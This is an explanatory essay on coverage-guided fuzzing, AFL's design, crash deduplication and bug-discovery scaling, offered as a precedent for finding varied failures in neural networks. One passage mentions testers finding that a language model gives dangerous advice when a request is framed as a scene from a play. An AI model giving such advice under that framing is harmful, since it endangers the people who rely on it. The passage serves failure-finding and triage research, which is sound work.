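# Coverage-guided fuzzing and crash deduplication as a precedent for finding varied AI failures

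## Searching for failures in software and in neural networks

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which a program, the fuzzer, runs the software on very large numbers of generated inputs and checks for failures. The name goes back to a 1988 class project at the University of Wisconsin, where Barton Miller had students feed random characters to standard Unix utilities. Between a quarter and a third of the utilities crashed. According to *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, a survey of the field by Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft all fuzzed their own products as part of development, and attackers fuzzed the same products hoping to find the flaws first.

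A single fuzzing run can produce thousands of crashes that come from a handful of mistakes in the code, and somebody has to work out which mistake caused each crash. People who look for failures in neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots, face a similar problem but have been measuring it for less time. How much of the experience with software applies to neural networks depends on details of how each kind of search works.

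### The fuzzing loop

Most modern fuzzers follow the same basic loop, which *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) describes. The user supplies sample inputs, such as a few small image files for a program that reads images. Each saved input is called a seed, and the collection is called the corpus. The fuzzer picks a seed, alters it (by flipping bits, deleting a stretch or splicing in part of another seed), runs the target program on the result and records what happens. If the run is interesting by some rule, the fuzzer adds the altered input to the corpus, where it may later be picked and altered again. Otherwise, the fuzzer discards it. The loop repeats until the fuzzer reaches a goal or runs out of time.

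A fuzzer's success depends almost entirely on its rule for which inputs are "interesting" enough to keep. A black-box fuzzer detects only whether the target crashed. It cannot distinguish a non-crashing input that got deep into the program from one that the program rejected at the first byte, so it has no basis for keeping one and dropping the other, and most black-box fuzzers never change their corpus.

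A grey-box fuzzer gets partial information from inside the run. Usually the compiler has added small recording instructions to the target, and these show which parts of the code each input reached. From such records the fuzzer computes coverage, a measure of how much of the target a set of inputs has exercised; a common version is edge coverage, which counts jumps from one block of code to the next. (White-box fuzzers go further and reason about the program's logic to construct an input that will take a particular branch. Manès and colleagues note that this typically costs far more computing per input.)

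Feedback can greatly reduce the number of inputs a fuzzer has to try. Suppose a program does nothing useful unless a file begins with a particular four-byte code. Random guessing hits that code about once in 4.3 billion tries. Now suppose the program compares the bytes one at a time, and the fuzzer keeps any input that gets one comparison further than before. It then has to try at most 256 values for each byte, or about a thousand in total, provided it always changes the first byte that is still wrong.

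The effect is large in real programs too. The developer of the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) compared strategies on GNU patch, a utility that applies edits to text files, starting from a dummy text file. AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz* reports that blind fuzzing reached 228 blocks of code, while fuzzing with AFL's feedback reached 1,765 after a comparable number of cycles. This was only one program, tested by the tool's own developer, so the ratio may not be typical.

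### Inputs, failures and bugs

A program might reserve a 16-byte strip of memory, called a buffer, for a user's name. If the programmer forgot to check the name's length before copying it in, any name longer than 16 bytes will run past the end of the buffer and overwrite whatever the program keeps next to it.

More than 10^40 inputs are exactly 17 bytes long, and all of them overflow the buffer, as do all longer inputs. A failure is one observed wrong behaviour on one input, so each of these inputs can cause a separate failure. But all these failures come from one bug, the missing length check, and adding one line fixes them all. In practice, researchers also count a group of crashes as one bug if a single fix removes them all.

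So the number of failures is a very poor measure of the number of bugs. When Klees and colleagues fuzzed cxxfilt, a utility that turns a compiler's internal names back into readable ones, they traced 31,103 crashing inputs to one bug and 2 to another. A developer who examined crashes at random would keep finding the first bug and probably never see the second.

Triage means sorting failures, finding their causes and deciding which to fix. It includes deduplication, or grouping failures so that each group contains the failures caused by one bug. Fuzzers do a rough version of this automatically, often with a stack hash, a fingerprint made from the last few function calls active at the moment of the crash. Triage also includes ranking the bugs by severity and trimming each failing input to show developers which part triggers the failure.

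### Deciding what counts as a failure

Any such search needs a way to tell a failure from a normal run, which testers call an oracle. For software, the usual oracle is the crash, which takes very little work to detect. When a program tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use, the operating system stops it with a signal that the fuzzer can catch. Nobody has to know what the program was supposed to do with the input, so the same oracle works for an image viewer and a database.

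The crash is also an incomplete oracle. In the buffer example, the 17th byte may overwrite memory the program never uses again, and the program then finishes normally. Or it may overwrite a pointer (a stored memory address) with another valid address, and the program then finishes with a wrong result. The fuzzer detects no failure in either case.

Sanitizers, which are sets of extra checks usually added by the compiler, deal with much of this by turning silent errors into visible ones. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) described a sanitizer for memory errors. It surrounds each buffer with a strip of forbidden memory and checks every read or write just before it happens. To keep the check fast, it maintains a table with one entry for every eight bytes of the program's memory. An entry of zero means the program may touch all eight bytes, a number k between 1 and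 7 means only the first k, and a negative number means none. The 16-byte name buffer takes up two entries, both zero, and the next entry is negative. When the copy reaches byte 17, the check finds the negative entry and the program stops with an error report, even if the write would have been harmless.

Serebryany and colleagues found that AddressSanitizer slowed a standard set of benchmark programs by 73% on average, and Clang's current manual, *AddressSanitizer*, gives a twofold slowdown as typical. By the time of the original paper, the tool had found over 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser. It misses some errors, because a write far beyond the end of one buffer can skip the forbidden strip and land inside another buffer, where writing is allowed. It should not produce false alarms. Other sanitizers detect other errors, such as the use of memory that the program never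 initialised, or two threads touching the same data at once.

A crash oracle with sanitizers takes computer time but almost no human time, and its reports nearly always point to real errors, so fuzzers can run unattended for weeks.

Some software errors don't cause a crash that a fuzzer can detect. For example, a compiler can translate a program wrongly, and a web application can leak its database while serving normal pages. Differential testing can catch some of these errors by giving the same input to two programs that should produce the same output. If the outputs differ, at least one program is probably wrong, but the method misses mistakes that both programs share.

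### What changes with a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training. Its basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its incoming numbers by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and constant b, a common choice is

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

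The result, a, is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the incoming numbers of the next. In an image classifier, pixel values go into the first layer and a score for each category comes out of the last. A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes by predicting one piece after another. Chatbots are language models with further training.

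This design removes two things that fuzzers rely on. The first is a code path that varies informatively with the input. A typical classifier performs the same multiplications and additions in the same order for a picture of a cat as for a picture of a lorry, so a single picture can exercise practically all of the code, and further pictures will hardly increase edge coverage. Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. Whether a different pattern of activations means a different behaviour is an open question that has to be settled by experiment.

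Neural networks also lack the crash as a sign of failure, because a network runs to completion whether its answer is right or wrong. Sometimes there is still an easy-to-use oracle, meaning a way to tell whether an answer is correct. Researchers make an adversarial example by altering an input slightly so that the network's answer becomes wrong, for instance by changing the pixels of a photograph so little that a person still sees the same bus. The right answer is the same for both photographs, so nobody has to look at the altered one to determine it. Arithmetic and computer code that comes with tests are also easy to check.

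Much of what people ask of language models is harder to check. If a model explains how two drugs interact or writes a ten-page proof, a layperson can't tell whether the answer is wrong, and a pharmacist or a mathematician may need a long time to tell. Testers can have another language model check the answers first, but that model also makes mistakes, so somebody has to check its judgments. The oracle, which decides whether an output is a failure, takes very little effort for software but may well be the most laborious part of the search for language models.

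The definition of a bug also needs adjusting for neural networks. A network's wrong answer can seldom be traced to a line of code that somebody can correct. Developers usually respond with more training, which changes many weights at once and may alter unrelated behaviour. Defining a bug as everything that one fix removes therefore works poorly for networks. The nearest counterpart is a fault, meaning a shared cause behind a group of failures. This definition is looser, so two competent people could group the same failures differently.

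### Relatives of known failures

Searches in both fields make new inputs from old ones, and an input made from a known failure tends to fail for the same reason. In the buffer example, if a 17-byte name causes a crash, changing its third letter produces another 17-byte name. The new name overflows the same buffer and adds another entry to the list of failures.

In September 2013, CERT, a software-security group at Carnegie Mellon University, released version 2.7 of its Basic Fuzzing Framework with an option to put crashing inputs back into the corpus as seeds. CERT advertised that this drastically increased the number of "uniquely-crashing" inputs. In the blog post *Fuzzer Puzzle*, the computer scientist John Regehr found part of the increase unsurprising, since inputs similar to one that crashes a program are likely to trigger the same bug in other ways. But he asked why the increase should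 be so drastic if "unique" meant a new bug.

A developer of the tool replied in the comments that "unique" referred to the stack trace, the list of active function calls at the moment of the crash. One bug can leave many different traces, he explained, especially when it corrupts the memory that holds the list. In his tests, the option had raised the count of unique crashes more than tenfold in a short time. CERT left it off by default because neither security researchers nor software vendors seemed ready for the volume. Regehr had noticed the same problem on a smaller scale. Developers would fix the bugs if they received five reports, but turn to other work if they received fifty.

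Inputs similar to a known failure can still be useful. Several readers of *Fuzzer Puzzle* argued that bugs cluster, because carelessly written code tends to have mistakes in more than one place, and because an input that reaches one bug has already passed the checks that would keep it from reaching others nearby. The developer also thought that reusing crashing inputs might uncover new bugs, but he had not tested it. Testers sometimes want variants of a known crash, too. AFL has a special mode that generates more crashing inputs from a single crash, to help an analyst judge whether an attacker could exploit the bug. But testers need a way to tell a variant of a known failure from a new one, and similarity between inputs is a weak guide. Regehr guessed that for any single bug one could define a distance that puts all the inputs that trigger it close together, but that the definition would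 probably be different for every bug.

The same thing can easily happen with a language model. Suppose a tester finds that a model gives dangerous advice when the request is written as a scene from a play. New characters, a new setting or a translation into French may each produce another failure, and by evening the tester may have a thousand. These may all come from one fault, or from five. An expert who spends ten minutes on each failure would need about 167 hours to read them all. If there are five faults, reading one example of each would take only 50 minutes, but the expert would have to know already which five to pick.

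Steering a search towards something new is a separate problem from telling whether what it found is new. AFL uses its coverage record for both, first to choose which inputs to keep as seeds and then to decide which crashes to report as distinct, so the two problems are easy to confuse. But mistakes have different consequences in each case. A fuzzer that keeps a useless seed wastes some computer time. A deduplication method that splits one bug into fifty groups wastes a week of a reviewer's time, and one that merges two bugs into a single group can hide the rarer one altogether. A bug like the smaller one in cxxfilt, which has only two crashing inputs, is easy to lose that way.

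## American Fuzzy Lop: how coverage feedback steers a search

American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, is one of the most widely used and copied fuzzers. Michał Zalewski, who released it in 2013, called it "a collection of hacks that have been tested in practice". Some earlier fuzzers also used coverage as feedback, but Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues write in *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop* that AFL became the de facto standard because it worked on new programs without special knowledge of them and found vulnerabilities with little manual effort.

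AFL follows the usual fuzzing loop and keeps its corpus as a queue, with the oldest seeds first. It takes the next seed, alters a copy and runs the target program on that copy, recording a trace of which jumps the program made and roughly how often it made them. AFL then compares the trace with a global map built from all earlier runs. If the trace contains anything new and the program finished normally, AFL adds the altered copy to the end of the queue.

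AFL usually makes thousands of copies of one seed before it moves on to the next.

### Recording a run

When the user compiles the target, AFL inserts a few instructions at each branch point. Zalewski's technical description, which AFL++ (the project that took over AFL's development) still hosts with a warning that it is outdated, boils them down to three lines of code. With simpler names, they are:

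```
here = RANDOM_NUMBER_OF_THIS_POINT
table[here ^ previous] += 1
previous = here >> 1
```

Each branch point has its own random number, which stays the same for every run. The first line loads that number. The second combines it with the number stored at the previous branch point and adds one to the matching entry of a table. The third changes the current number slightly and stores it for the next branch point.

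The symbol `^` stands for XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. `>> 1` moves all the digits one place to the right and drops the last one. To see why AFL needs this shift, suppose block A has the number 1100 and block B has 1010. Without the shift, a jump from A to B and a jump from B to A would both give 0110, and a jump from any block to itself would give 0000. With the shift, A to B gives 1100, B to A gives 1001, A to A gives 1010 and B to B gives 1111, so all four jumps have separate entries in the table.

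The 64 kB table holds 65,536 one-byte counters. Because the numbers are random, two different jumps sometimes share a counter. Zalewski estimated that these collisions affect 0.75% of jumps in a program with 1,000 branches, 7% with 10,000 and 30% with 50,000, and that most programs people fuzz have between 2,000 and 10,000. A collision can make AFL discard a useful input, because a new jump may look like one already recorded. AFL has to read the table after every run, which takes microseconds at 64 kB. A larger table would have fewer collisions but take longer to read.

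AFL records jumps between blocks because a list of visited blocks leaves out their order. A run through blocks A, B, C, D, E and a run through A, B, D, C, E visit the same five blocks, but only the second jumps from B to D. Zalewski cared about order because he thought security flaws come more often from steps in an unexpected order than from merely reaching a new block.

The counters also show how often each jump happened. AFL sorts these hit counts into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. If a loop runs 48 times instead of 47, AFL ignores the change because both counts fall in the same bucket, but it treats a piece of code running twice instead of once as new. Each counter is one byte and returns to zero after 255, so a jump that happens exactly 256 times looks as if it never happened. Zalewski accepted this flaw because it is rare.

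### Deciding what is new

The eight buckets fit into one byte, with one bit for each. In AFL's source code, the global map begins with every bit set to 1, and each run that ends normally clears the bits for the buckets it reached. A run is new if it reaches a bucket whose bit is still 1. On a 64-bit machine the code checks eight counters at once, so the test adds very little time to a run.

AFL compares runs by their jumps and hit counts, not by their whole paths. Suppose one run goes A, B, C, D, E and another goes A, B, C, A, E. The second run is new because it jumps from C to A and from A to E. A third run goes A, B, C, A, B, C, A, B, C, D, E. Its path is very different, but every jump in it has already occurred in one of the other runs. AFL keeps it only because of its hit counts, since it goes from A to B three times instead of once. If every new path counted, each extra pass through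 a loop would produce another "new" input, and the corpus would soon fill up with near-copies.

According to Zalewski, the queue for most programs grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 seeds. New jumps account for 10–30% of these, and new hit counts account for the rest.

AFL adds new seeds to its queue without replacing the old ones. Some earlier fuzzers kept only the best input and replaced it whenever they found one with higher coverage. That works badly when a program accepts several kinds of input. GNU patch, for example, reads edits in more than one format, and a file often can't make progress in one format without losing progress in another. A fuzzer that keeps only one input would continue developing whichever format got ahead first. AFL can keep a half-finished file in each format and improve them separately. Zalewski found that keeping only the best input did not do substantially better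 than blind fuzzing in his tests.

### Finding four bytes

Suppose a program reads four bytes and checks them in order against the letters LYNX. Each check is a separate branch. The program stops at the first mismatch and crashes if all four bytes match. The starting seed is AAAA.

Random guessing needs about 4.3 billion tries, as with any four-byte code. At a thousand runs per second this takes about 50 days.

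A simple coverage-guided fuzzer might change one randomly chosen byte of its newest saved input to a random value. It has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the byte it needs to change and a 1 in 256 chance of giving it the right value, so it succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average. The first success might be LAAA, which passes the first check and so makes a new jump, and the fuzzer saves it. Getting from LAAA to LYAA takes another 1,024 tries on average, and so on. All four bytes take 4,096 tries on average, or about four seconds. Changes that spoil a correct byte do no lasting harm, because the fuzzer only alters a copy of the saved input.

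This assumes that the fuzzer always works from its newest input. If it picks all its saved inputs equally often, it wastes many tries on older ones, which cannot reach the next check with a single change. The number of saved inputs grows from one to four during the search, so the average total becomes 1,024 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 10,240 tries, still about 400,000 times fewer than blind guessing. AFL's real mutations are more varied, so its numbers would differ, but it also saves tries by keeping inputs that reach new code.

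They disappear if the program compares all four bytes in one step, as a single 32-bit number. Coverage feedback helps only when partial progress makes the program run differently. Here, LYNA has three correct bytes and AAAA has none, but both fail the same comparison and make the same jump, so the fuzzer doesn't save LYNA. Changing one byte of AAAA can never produce LYNX, and finding it by random guessing again takes 4.3 billion tries.

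AFL lets the user work around this by supplying a dictionary of likely words and codes to insert into inputs. AFL++ can also have the compiler split a large comparison into smaller ones, which brings back the separate steps. It can also record the values that the program compares and try copying them into the input at different places. The AFL++ documentation recommends this second method as usually the better one, provided the program does not transform the input before comparing it.

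### Choosing and altering seeds

As the queue grows, many older seeds become redundant because newer ones reach everything they reach and more. AFL therefore marks a smaller set of seeds as "favored". For each entry in its coverage table, it looks at the seeds that reach that entry and picks the one with the lowest running time multiplied by file size. It then goes through the whole table. Whenever it finds an entry that isn't covered by a favored seed yet, it marks the seed picked for that entry as favored and marks every entry that seed reaches as covered.

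Suppose seed P reaches entries 1, 2 and 3 with a score of 50, seed Q reaches entries 1 and 2 with a score of 10, and seed R reaches entries 3 and 4 with a score of 20. Q has the lowest score for entries 1 and 2, and R has the lowest for entries 3 and 4. AFL favors Q and R and keeps P in the queue as an ordinary seed.

The favored set is usually five to ten times smaller than the queue. AFL occasionally uses the ordinary seeds too, even though they look redundant. As long as any favored seed is unused, AFL skips ordinary seeds 99% of the time. Once it has used every favored seed, it skips ordinary seeds 95% of the time if it has used them before and 75% of the time if it has not.

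AFL also gives each seed a score that determines how many randomly mutated copies to make from it. Seeds score higher if they run quickly, reach many entries in the coverage map, joined the queue recently or descend from a long line of earlier seeds.

The alterations are fairly crude. AFL first makes systematic changes, such as flipping 1 to 32 bits at a time, adding or subtracting numbers up to 35, and inserting values like 0 or the largest possible integer. It then makes random changes, stacking up to 128 of them in one copy. If it gets through the whole queue without finding anything new, it also starts splicing pairs of seeds. With small exceptions, none of this depends on what the program does with a particular byte, so the search gets its direction almost entirely from which inputs AFL keeps.

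### How much each part helps

Zalewski's test on GNU patch compared blind fuzzing, two simpler kinds of feedback, and AFL's full feedback. All the versions started from the same dummy text file.

| Feedback | Blocks reached | Edges reached | Input with the highest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one round | 182 | 205 | First 2 bytes of an edit file |
| None, many rounds | 228 | 265 | First 4 bytes of an edit file |
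| Blocks | 855 | 1,130 | Almost valid edit file |
| Edges | 1,452 | 2,070 | Edit file with one chunk |
| Edges and hit counts | 1,765 | 2,597 | Edit file with four chunks |

Even the simplest feedback nearly quadrupled the number of blocks. Hit counts probably explain the increase from one chunk to four, since each extra chunk would make the program repeat the same loop.

The advantage was much smaller in a second test, in which Zalewski started from a valid edit file and switched off the random changes. Blind fuzzing then reached 1,101 blocks, and the full model reached 1,452, about a third more. The full model also found the only crash. Starting from a good file may have made feedback much less necessary than in the first test, although removing the random changes could also have narrowed the gap.

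Fioraldi and colleagues ran a much larger test. They altered nine of AFL's design choices one at a time and compared each altered version with the original on 25 programs that contain known bugs. They ran each fuzzer for 23 hours and repeated every run 20 times to reduce the effect of chance. The scores below measure how many bugs each version found. Each score depends on which versions were in the comparison, so scores can be compared only within a row.

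| Design choice in AFL | Original AFL | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Counting hits | 74.4 | Edges only: 88.1 |
| Keeping anything new | 83.3 | Keeping only inputs that raise a coverage score: 70.2; both rules: 83.1 |
| Favoring a small set of seeds | 87.0 | Ignoring speed and size: 90.1; no favored set: 81.9 |
| Scoring seeds for effort | 90.5 | Random score: 93.5; always maximum: 88.9; no bonus for new seeds: 87.6; always minimum: 81.1 |
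| Oldest seeds first | 82.9 | Newest first: 90.3; random order: 82.9 |
| Splicing as a separate stage | 94.7 | Splicing among the random changes: 97.2 |
| Trimming seeds | 88.8 | No trimming: 99.3 |
| Standard time limit | 94.7 | Double time limit: 97.4 |
| Allowing collisions | 89.4 | No collisions from random numbering: 96.5 |

In eight of the nine comparisons, at least one altered version scored higher than AFL. But most of the differences on individual programs were not statistically significant, and none were in the time-limit comparison. Trimming gave one of the firmer results. Before altering a seed, AFL tries to delete parts of it without changing its trace. The version that skipped this step came first on eight programs, five of them by a statistically significant margin. All five read structured inputs, such as PDF files, where almost any deletion changes the trace, so AFL spent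 time on failed deletions that it could have spent fuzzing.

The rule of keeping anything new did better than every alternative, though its lead over the combined rule was negligible. The version that only tried to raise a coverage score did much worse on average, but on four programs it found significantly more bugs than the others. On one of these, an interpreter for the programming language PHP, it was the only version to find any bugs, even though it never increased coverage beyond that of the starting inputs. Fioraldi and colleagues suggest that the bugs were in code near the starting inputs, behind conditions that a fuzzer cannot satisfy quickly, and that the other versions were exploring elsewhere. So a search for new behaviour can leave a buggy area too early.

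The result for hit counts shows another difficulty, deciding how small a difference should count as new. With buckets, AFL can count the same jump as new up to eight times. On Grok, an image library, AFL found more bugs and reached more code when it tracked only edges, probably because the original version filled its corpus with seeds that were too similar. But hit counts gave AFL slightly better coverage on a separate set of 22 programs, where Fioraldi and colleagues measured only coverage. Near-duplicates also seem to explain why AFL without a favored set found only two bugs in Grok, while the versions with one found six.

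No setting was best for every program. Taking the newest seeds first raised the average score, as the four-byte example would suggest, but did worse than the original order on the mruby interpreter. Fioraldi and colleagues recommend that anyone running several fuzzers side by side include one without hit counts. They also suggest running several copies of the version with random effort scores, because its results varied so much that one copy might do very well.

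### Setting crashing inputs aside

AFL does not normally use crashing inputs as seeds. In the normal mode, the function in AFL's source code that saves interesting inputs adds an input to the queue only if the program finished without crashing or timing out. AFL checks a crash against a separate map that contains only crashes. If the crash passes AFL's rule for "unique" crashes, AFL saves the input in a separate folder and never adds it to the queue.

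AFL also leaves its main coverage map unchanged when an input crashes, even if that input reached new code. If a later input reaches that code without crashing, AFL still treats this as a discovery and saves the later input as a seed.

AFL applies the same policy to the user's starting inputs. It stops with an error if one of them crashes the program, unless the user has told it to skip such files. According to the error message, users should supply "interesting inputs - but not ones that cause an outright crash".

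AFL loses little by doing this, because the seed that led to the crash stays in the queue. In the four-byte example, LYNX crashes the program and goes into the crash folder, but its parent LYNA stays in the queue. LYNA passes three of the four checks, so AFL keeps nearly all its progress toward the bug. According to AFL's user guide, each crash's file name points back to its non-crashing parent, which helps developers find out what went wrong.

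However, refusing to breed from failures limits how often AFL hits the same bug but does not prevent it. With the simple one-byte mutation, 1 in 1,024 altered copies of LYNA will be LYNX, so a million more copies would cause nearly a thousand crashes. In this tiny program they all follow the same path, so AFL would save only one. In a larger program, the same bug can cause crashes along many different paths, and AFL would save more of them. It therefore still needs a separate way to sort the crashes.

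CERT's option to put crashing inputs back into the corpus had the opposite effect. AFL generates new inputs from crashing ones only in a separate mode for studying a crash the tester already has.

In this crash exploration mode, every starting input must crash the program. The saving function makes the same check but now discards altered copies that do not crash. AFL also discards those that take no new path, then alters the rest again. The user guide describes the result as a small collection of files that an analyst can examine quickly. The files may show how much control an attacker has over the memory address involved in the crash, and whether the program can continue past its first forbidden read and do something more dangerous.

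Both modes use the same loop and coverage record. The tester decides at the start whether to look for new bugs or learn more about a known one, and AFL does not mix the two in one session.

### Changes in AFL++

Zalewski stopped maintaining AFL in 2017, and most development since then has gone into AFL++. Its *Changelog* lists several changes to the parts described here, including one in version 4.00c that renamed "unique crashes" to "saved crashes" on the status screen. The new label is meant to be more precise, since the old one suggested that each file stood for a separate bug.

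AFL++ has also reduced the problems with the coverage table. Since version 4.20c, it has supported up to 4 billion edges, compared with 6 million before, and it can enlarge the table to suit the program. Fioraldi and colleagues note that a larger table slows the fuzzer down considerably, so there is still a trade-off between speed and collisions. The counters in AFL++ also no longer return to zero, so a jump that happens 256 times is still recorded.

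Version 4.21c introduced a new way of choosing seeds, which the developers based on queue data that would take one processor core two years to produce. They reported a noticeable improvement in coverage, "although the results seem counterintuitive". Version 4.31c switched off the separate splicing stage by default because research had found it counterproductive, though AFL++ turns it back on after two passes through the queue without finding anything new. This fits the comparison by Fioraldi and colleagues, in which splicing worked better as one of the random changes.

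Since version 4.08c, AFL++ has also begun a run with mutations that tend to find new paths and switched to mutations that tend to cause crashes if ten minutes pass without a find. That could help with programs like the PHP interpreter, where the bugs were close to code that the fuzzer had already reached, but the changelog gives no measurements. AFL++ still requires at least one starting input that does not crash the program.

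## Böhme and Falk: why each new bug costs more than the last

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how much it helps to run a fuzzer on more machines when it stops finding anything new. They fuzzed almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, and concluded that extra machines find the same bugs much sooner but find few additional ones.

Most of the programs, 263 in all, came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Böhme and Falk ran LibFuzzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer from Google, four times on each of these, for six hours each time. They also ran it 20 times for six hours on each of 25 programs from a Google test suite, all of which contain a known vulnerability (a bug that an attacker could exploit). They ran AFL ten times on each of six other programs, for 96 hours on five of them and 90 days on the XML library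 libxml2.

LibFuzzer often found almost nothing new after the first few minutes when it used the starting inputs that came with the OSS-Fuzz programs. Böhme and Falk therefore removed these inputs, so their results for this group describe fuzzing from scratch. A team with a well-developed corpus is already much further along the curve.

### Cheap repeats, expensive discoveries

Twice as many machines can find the same bugs in half the time. One machine needed 5 hours and 40 minutes to expose a set of vulnerabilities in the test suite, and 512 machines would need less than a minute.

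Böhme and Falk describe the cost of finding more bugs in the same time as exponential, because each doubling of the machines adds only about the same number of bugs as the doubling before. If two machines find one more bug than a single machine, four find two more than the single machine and eight find three more. Finding ten more would take 1,024 machines.

They illustrate it with an imaginary case. Google finds nothing new in a month with 25,000 machines, then switches to 2.5 million and finds five critical bugs. After Google fixes them, an attacker would need 250 million machines to find another five in a month. With 5 million machines, the attacker should expect about 0.75 bugs, which is 5 × log 2 / log 100. (Böhme and Falk put the chance of finding one at 15% or less, apparently because they left out the factor of five.)

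To test the pattern, Böhme and Falk plotted the number of additional finds against the logarithm of the number of machines and fitted a straight line. The share of the variation that the line explained, called R², was over 98% for the OSS-Fuzz programs. For vulnerabilities in the test suite, it was 98.6% in one-minute campaigns and 97.3% in eight-minute ones. For edge coverage on the test-suite programs that seldom crashed, it averaged 96.9%.

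The line fitted AFL's results less well. On three of the six programs, R² for the number of new seeds was above 97%, but on the other three each doubling brought less than the one before. On Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, 64 machines covered no more of AFL's coverage table than eight. On Libxml2, by contrast, discoveries suddenly increased. When Böhme and Falk extended the curve to three months, they found two straight stretches instead of one. A steady gain per doubling therefore describes most of these runs well, but the gains on a single program can be larger or smaller for long periods.

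Böhme and Falk simulated campaigns on hundreds of machines by recording what one machine found and when, then dividing the times by the number of machines. If one machine found a bug after 64 minutes, they counted it as a bug that 64 machines would find after one minute. Their recordings cannot confirm the claim that more machines find the same bugs faster, because dividing the times guarantees that result. The claim about additional bugs does rest on evidence, but that evidence comes from running one machine for longer. For example, the result for 256 machines running for one minute comes from one machine running for a little over four hours.

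The method also assumes that machines coordinate without overhead, so that each can immediately use every seed that any other has found. In a small test, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers running at once without sharing seeds scaled little better than 32 black-box fuzzers. Real machines coordinate less perfectly than the method assumes, so finding an additional bug probably takes more computing power than the curves suggest.

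### Five bugs and eleven thousand crashes

A simple model of black-box fuzzing produces the same pattern. Suppose that every input is an independent random draw and that bug i has a fixed probability pᵢ of causing a failure on any one input. The chance that one input misses the bug is 1 − pᵢ, and the chance that n inputs all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them hits it is therefore 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all the bugs gives the expected number found:

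S(n) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

Ten machines try ten times as many inputs as one machine in the same period, so the number of inputs, n, becomes 10n. Running one machine ten times as long has the same effect.

A hypothetical program has five bugs, with probabilities of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ per input. On average, a fuzzer needs 1/pᵢ inputs to hit bug i for the first time, so it needs a thousand inputs for the most common bug and ten million for the rarest. At a thousand inputs per second, the average waits are 1 second, 10 seconds, 100 seconds, 17 minutes and 2.8 hours. A sixth bug at 10⁻⁸ would take 28 hours, and a seventh at 10⁻⁹ would take more than 11 days.

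| Inputs tried | Expected bugs found | Expected crashes | Crashes from the commonest bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.74 | 11 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2.74 | 111 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.73 | 1,111 | 1,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 4.63 | 11,111 | 10,000 |

Each tenfold increase in inputs adds about one bug, until no bugs are left to find. The bug count would appear to plateau, because the first three bugs turn up within a couple of minutes and the fifth may not appear until hours later.

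Meanwhile, crashes continue at a constant rate. After ten million inputs, the expected total is about 11,111, of which about 10,000 come from the most common bug, 1,000 from the next and only one from the rarest. The large differences between the bugs' probabilities cause both the plateau and the pile of duplicates. A fuzzer that runs long enough to have a fair chance of hitting a one-in-ten-million bug will hit a one-in-a-thousand bug thousands of times. Real crash collections can be just as lopsided, as Klees and colleagues found in their cxxfilt experiment.

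The work of triage grows along with the amount of computing. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 inputs brings about ten more crashes and one more bug. Going from one million to ten million also brings about one more bug, but with 10,000 more crashes. If a person had to read every crash, the later bug would take a thousand times as much reading as the earlier one. Good deduplication could remove nearly all that reading, but it would not make the fuzzer hit the rare bug any sooner.

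Under the same formula, finding a known bug again takes relatively little computing. For a single rare bug, the chance of a hit is roughly n × pᵢ while this product is small, so twice the machines give almost twice the chance. The gains shrink noticeably only when n gets close to 1/pᵢ, where the chance is already 63%. Finding a series of new bugs takes more computing because each is harder to hit than the last.

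### What the rule depends on

Each doubling adds the same number of bugs only if the bugs' probabilities are spread evenly over the orders of magnitude, with about as many between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ as between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and so on down the scale. This means the logarithm of the probability is uniformly distributed.

Böhme and Falk call this a power law, but most power laws lead to a different result. If the probability of the i-th most common bug were proportional to 1/i², the number of bugs found would grow roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. Finding twice as many bugs would then take about four times as many inputs, far fewer than if the required inputs grew exponentially with the number of bugs.

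The rule also fails if all the bugs are equally likely. If each input has a 10⁻⁵ chance of triggering each of five bugs, the expected number found is 0.5 after 10,000 inputs, 3.2 after 100,000 and almost 5 after a million. Nearly all the discoveries happen within two orders of magnitude in the number of inputs.

Böhme and Falk simulated the even spread by drawing a random number X between 0 and 32 for each bug and setting the bug's chance of turning up on one machine, within the time budget, to 2^−X. In a talk at the event It Will Never Work in Theory, Böhme explained why this produces a straight line. A single bug almost certainly stays hidden up to some number of machines and almost certainly turns up beyond it, so its curve looks like a step. Ten bugs with steps in different places make a wobbly line, and a thousand make a nearly straight one.

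The evidence that actual bugs are spread this way is indirect. Nobody knows their real probabilities, but the measured curves look like the simulated ones. That resemblance could end beyond the range of the measurements, and Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, a blog post by one of the company's data scientists, explains why nobody can rule this out. Suppose each input has a 10⁻⁴ chance of triggering each of ten bugs, and a 10⁻⁹ chance of triggering each of another ten. After a million inputs, the fuzzer has almost certainly found the first ten, the curve is flat, and the chance that any of the other ten has appeared is about 1%. No method of extrapolating the curve would reveal that half the bugs remain.

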